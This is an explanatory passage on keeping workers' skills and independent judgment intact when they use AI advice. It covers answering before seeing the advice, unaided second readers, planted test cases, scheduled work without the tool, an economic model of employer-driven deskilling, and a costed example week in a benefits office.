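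Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the dislike was fairly mild. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer that chose software by user satisfaction might pick the version that misleads its staff most.

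The benefit depended partly on how much people enjoyed effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (ingredient and replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier first step.

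de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, describes a later experiment that found a similar pattern. People in that experiment engaged with the forcing when they felt able to solve the problem themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. This is bad news for trainees, because the cases on which they most need practice are those on which they are likeliest to enter a token answer and wait. Experts may have the opposite complaint, that withholding advice they can evaluate perfectly well is tedious.

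The effect could also fade with repetition, as it does with warnings that people learn to dismiss. De Jong adds that someone who reflects only when the software prompts her may not learn to do so without it. Nearly all the tests lasted a single session, so neither worry has been settled.

People who answer before seeing the advice may still defer to it. The Swedish doctors and students in the eardrum experiment all answered first, yet they abandoned a correct diagnosis about half the time when the advice was wrong. The more dependable benefit is a record of what people thought before they saw the advice, which lets an employer count how often the advice corrected them and how often it misled them. The drawbacks are perhaps an extra minute per case and any errors people make by resisting good advice.

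### A second person who has not seen the advice

Many European breast-screening programs have two specialists read every mammogram. If the two disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. American clinics usually rely on one reader. A second reading roughly doubles the specialists' work, but it helps because two people tend to miss different cancers.

If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Real pairs do worse because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. When both readers look at the same AI output, its errors can also lead them to make the same mistake.

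In the British eye-tracking study, unaided readers caught 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, and readers using the AI caught 39%. If two such readers were otherwise independent, both would miss about 8% of these cancers unaided (0.29 × 0.29) and about 37% with the AI (0.61 × 0.61). The study was small, and the calculation leaves out the cancers that the AI helps people find, but it shows how two readers using the AI can provide much less protection against its misses than two unaided readers.

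Showing the AI's output to only one of the readers would keep their judgments independent. The clinic could rotate who reads without the AI so that everyone stays in practice. The second reader should not see the first reader's opinion either, because a colleague's answer can anchor her as easily as a computer's.

Losing some independence may still be worthwhile if patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reported a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women. In one group, AI rated each scan's risk, sent most scans to one reader and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Readers in that group found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. A clinic would struggle to justify returning to two unaided readers just to preserve their skill. The trial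 did not measure how well its readers would do without the AI, but a clinic could use some of the saved time to test this with its own readers.

Outside medical screening, a second assessment is harder to use as a check because there may be no test like a biopsy to settle a disagreement. Two caseworkers who disagree about a family have at least found a case worth discussing, but they learn very little from each other's agreement if both had already seen the same score.

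### Planted cases

Airport screeners rarely see a bomb, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Within seconds, a message tells the screener that the threat was artificial and whether she caught it. If she did, she checks the real bag before letting it through. The machine records each result, which gives the airport a running measure of performance.

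Research on threat image projection has focused more on measuring screeners' performance than on keeping them alert. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend using a large, representative library of threats and pooling many results before judging anyone. Some threat images are harder to detect than others, and a screener who gets several hard ones will look worse than she is. It is difficult to establish whether projected threats help screeners catch real ones, because real ones are so rare.

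Planting may also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that the rarity of targets mainly makes people less willing to report one, so adding targets should increase false alarms as well as reduce misses. False alarms are more serious at a child-abuse hotline, where one sends a social worker to a family's home, than at an airport, where one leads to a bag search.

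In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A hospital that tested its radiologists only in sessions where cancer is common would therefore overestimate how well they detect it in routine screening.

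To test how staff handle an algorithm's errors, an employer would plant cases with wrong advice attached. This is the design of the Pakistani physicians' trial, moved into ordinary work. It would need several things:

- cases with a known answer, such as old scans with a confirmed diagnosis or benefit claims with an arithmetic error
- files realistic enough that staff cannot recognize them as fakes
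- a reliable way to stop a planted case before anyone treats, pays or visits a person who does not exist
- some cases with correct advice, so that staff cannot score well by rejecting everything
- staff who know that planted cases exist and what the employer will do with the results

The first requirement rules out many of the decisions that call for the most judgment. An office could plant an application with a miscalculated income, but where experienced workers would disagree about a family, it could not mark one answer as wrong. For such cases, the exercises proposed as training for critical use, in which trainees discuss past referrals, are a better model.

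### Regular work without the tool

Someone who answers before seeing the advice still knows it is coming, and may try less hard. A session with the software off removes that expectation. It is also the only arrangement here that directly exercises the skill people would need in an outage, and it resembles the manual flying that the FAA encourages pilots to do on quiet flights.

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that by late 2026 American hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, gives the example of Banner Health, an Arizona-based hospital system that scrutinizes every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This controls which tools trainees get but does not in itself give them time to work without AI.

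It is unclear how many hospitals, if any, schedule regular unaided work to protect skill. Doctors at the Japanese endoscopy center had a similar arrangement, moving between rooms with and without the software. But the Polish doctors also alternated, and their unassisted detection fell, so alternating is not a proven safeguard.

Hospital leaders disagree about how many of their skills doctors need to keep. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a discussion in which Eric Poon of Duke Health said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there, and asked which skills doctors need to keep. Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalled worrying that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because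 the technology can deal with many of those complications.

Chehade's example supports letting some skills lapse, but only after something else can replace them. Before the technology improved, patients with complications needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen. A hospital would have to know whether it was past that stage before it stopped teaching the older skill.

Other employers' plans are also mostly proposals. In Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026), a training strategist at a behavioral health provider asks how much deskilling is acceptable and with what safeguards. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want organizations that use AI agents to rotate human overseers, train them to recognize fatigue and preserve their knowledge of the work. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*,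 a news article on deskilling in medicine, notes that no clinical trial has shown that any strategy prevents it.

Unaided work can harm the people it serves. In the pooled colonoscopy trials, the software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points. By that figure, a doctor who did 30 of her 300 yearly colonoscopies unaided would miss adenomas in two or three patients that the software would have helped her find. With scans or written files, a hospital can avoid most of this harm by running the software afterward and having a colleague check any disagreement before anyone acts on the result.

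### When an informed employer lets skill decline

These arrangements all give up some output now for skill later, and an employer may understand the exchange perfectly well and still refuse it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, set out a mathematical model of this choice in April 2026. An employer decides what share of a worker's task to do with AI, knowing that the worker's skill falls with use and recovers with practice. The model's variables are:

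- *S*, the worker's skill, measured as what she can produce without AI
- *S̄*, the skill she would reach with constant unaided practice
- *u*, the share of the work done with AI, from 0 to 1
- *κ*, how quickly skill builds and fades
- *α*, what the tool adds whatever the worker's skill
- *β*, how much the tool's value depends on her skill
- *γ*, how fast the benefit shrinks as she uses the tool more
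- *δ*, the discount rate, or how much less the employer values output next year than output today

Skill changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\big(\bar{S}(1-u) - S\big)$$

so it drifts toward *S̄* if she never uses AI and toward zero if she always does. Her output *y* at any moment is

$$y = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

The first part is what she produces unaided and the second is what she produces with the tool. The solution is simplest when *β* is 1. The employer's best level of use, as long as it falls between 0 and 1, is then

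$$u^* = \frac{1}{2\gamma}\left(\alpha - \frac{\kappa \bar{S}}{\kappa+\delta}\right)$$

The fraction in the brackets is the present value of the future skill lost through a little more AI use. The employer adopts the tool whenever *α* is larger than this fraction. Because the employer discounts the future, the fraction is always less than *S̄*, the full long-run loss of skill per unit of use. The tool's long-run return per unit is *α* − *γu*. If *α* is large enough to justify adoption but *α* − *γu* is less than *S̄*, the worker eventually produces less than she did before she had the tool. The employer foresees this and adopts the tool anyway, because it values the early gains more than the later losses.

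Suppose *S̄* = 1, *β* = 1, *γ* = 0.15, *κ* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, which Caosun and Aral use in their examples, and *α* = 0.9, an invented value that keeps the arithmetic simple. None of these numbers is a measurement. The cost term is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so the employer's best level of use is (0.9 − 0.75) ÷ 0.3 = 0.5, or half of the work.

| Time since adoption (illustration) | Skill | Output |
|---|---|---|
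| Just before | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At once | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 years | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 5 years | 0.61 | 1.02 |
| 10 years | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Output jumps by 41%, drops below its old level after almost six years, and settles 9% below it. Discounted at 10% a year, total output is worth 10.4, compared with 10 without the tool, so the employer gains from using it. An employer with a discount rate of only 3% would not use the tool. If the first employer banned the tool after many years, the worker would need about 2.3 years to regain half of her lost skill.

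Telling employers about deskilling would therefore not be enough to stop it. The problem gets worse when a manager who will soon move on decides how much staff use AI. In an example from Caosun and Aral, a manager with a three-year horizon has staff use AI for 26% of their work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. They suggest tying managers' pay to how skilled their staff are several years later. They also suggest having people reason before seeing the AI's version, because their expertise then makes more difference to the result (a higher *β*).

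When the tool depends little on skill (*β* well below 1), the model can produce a permanent split among workers. Those who start above a certain level of skill use the tool sparingly and keep improving, while those who start below that level rely on the tool more and more until they have no skill left. An employer would then have a strong reason to keep trainees off the tool until they had passed that level, but nobody knows what the level is in any real occupation.

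The model's main weakness is that it assumes using AI always reduces skill, which the colonoscopy studies could not settle. It would not fit the customer-support agents who worked faster during outages. It also tracks a single skill, so it ignores anything new that people learn. Related models share the central assumption. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI use lowers skill because people put in less effort, and the possible fall in productivity disappears if skills hardly fade. Because these models assume deskilling, their close agreement is not independent evidence of it.

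*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) extends the analysis to include the chance that the AI fails. The firm then has a reason to keep people engaged in the work, even though they produce less than the AI, because their skill is its backup. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, adds a distinction between junior and senior staff and assumes that only unassisted practice with real consequences produces senior judgment. Under that assumption, a firm must deliberately give juniors work that the tool does not cover, and make them answerable for it, or it will stop producing its own seniors.

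### A sample week in a benefits office

In an example with invented figures, ten caseworkers at a benefits office each decide 20 applications a day using a software score. An application takes 20 minutes with the score and would take 25 without it. Deciding the week's 1,000 applications takes 333 of the office's 350 weekly staff hours.

| Arrangement | How it runs | Extra hours a week |
|---|---|---|
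| Decide first | Caseworkers enter a provisional decision and one reason before the score appears, which takes a minute on each of 950 applications | 16 |
| Second assessment | A colleague decides 40 randomly chosen applications again, seeing neither the score nor the first decision, and the two discuss about eight disagreements for 15 minutes each | 21 |
| Planted cases | Each caseworker gets one invented application a week, half of them with a wrong score, and a supervisor spends four hours writing and checking them | 7 |
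| Unaided half-day | Once a fortnight, each caseworker decides ten applications without a score, and a supervisor reviews any large disagreement with the software before a letter goes out | 6 |

The total is about 50 hours, or 14% of staff time. The office has only 17 hours to spare, so it would have to hire an eleventh caseworker. The software saves about 83 hours a week, and the schedule would use about three-fifths of that. A manager who has promised the city those savings will probably drop the second assessments first, since they take the most time. Cutting them from 40 a week to 20 would save about 10 hours.

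The office would learn more from the planted cases about its staff as a whole than about any one caseworker. If staff caught 70% of the roughly 250 wrong scores planted in a year, the margin of error on that rate would be about 6 percentage points. Each caseworker would see only 25 of them, so an individual's rate would have a margin of about 18 points and be far too imprecise to use in an annual review.

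Some parts of the schedule have better evidence than others. Experiments support deciding first as a way to reduce deference, but those with members of the public lasted minutes, and some participants also rejected good advice. Double reading and planted images come from work with scans and luggage, where there is something definite to find, and nobody has shown that they work for benefit claims. The fortnightly half-day has the least evidence. No study shows whether ten applications a fortnight are enough to maintain a caseworker's skill, or whether she needs the half-day at all if she already makes a serious provisional decision on every other case.

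The office could answer some of this itself by starting five randomly chosen caseworkers on the schedule six months before the other five. It would test all ten without the score at the beginning and again just before the second group joined. With so few people, the comparison would detect only a large difference, so several offices would have to run it and pool their results.
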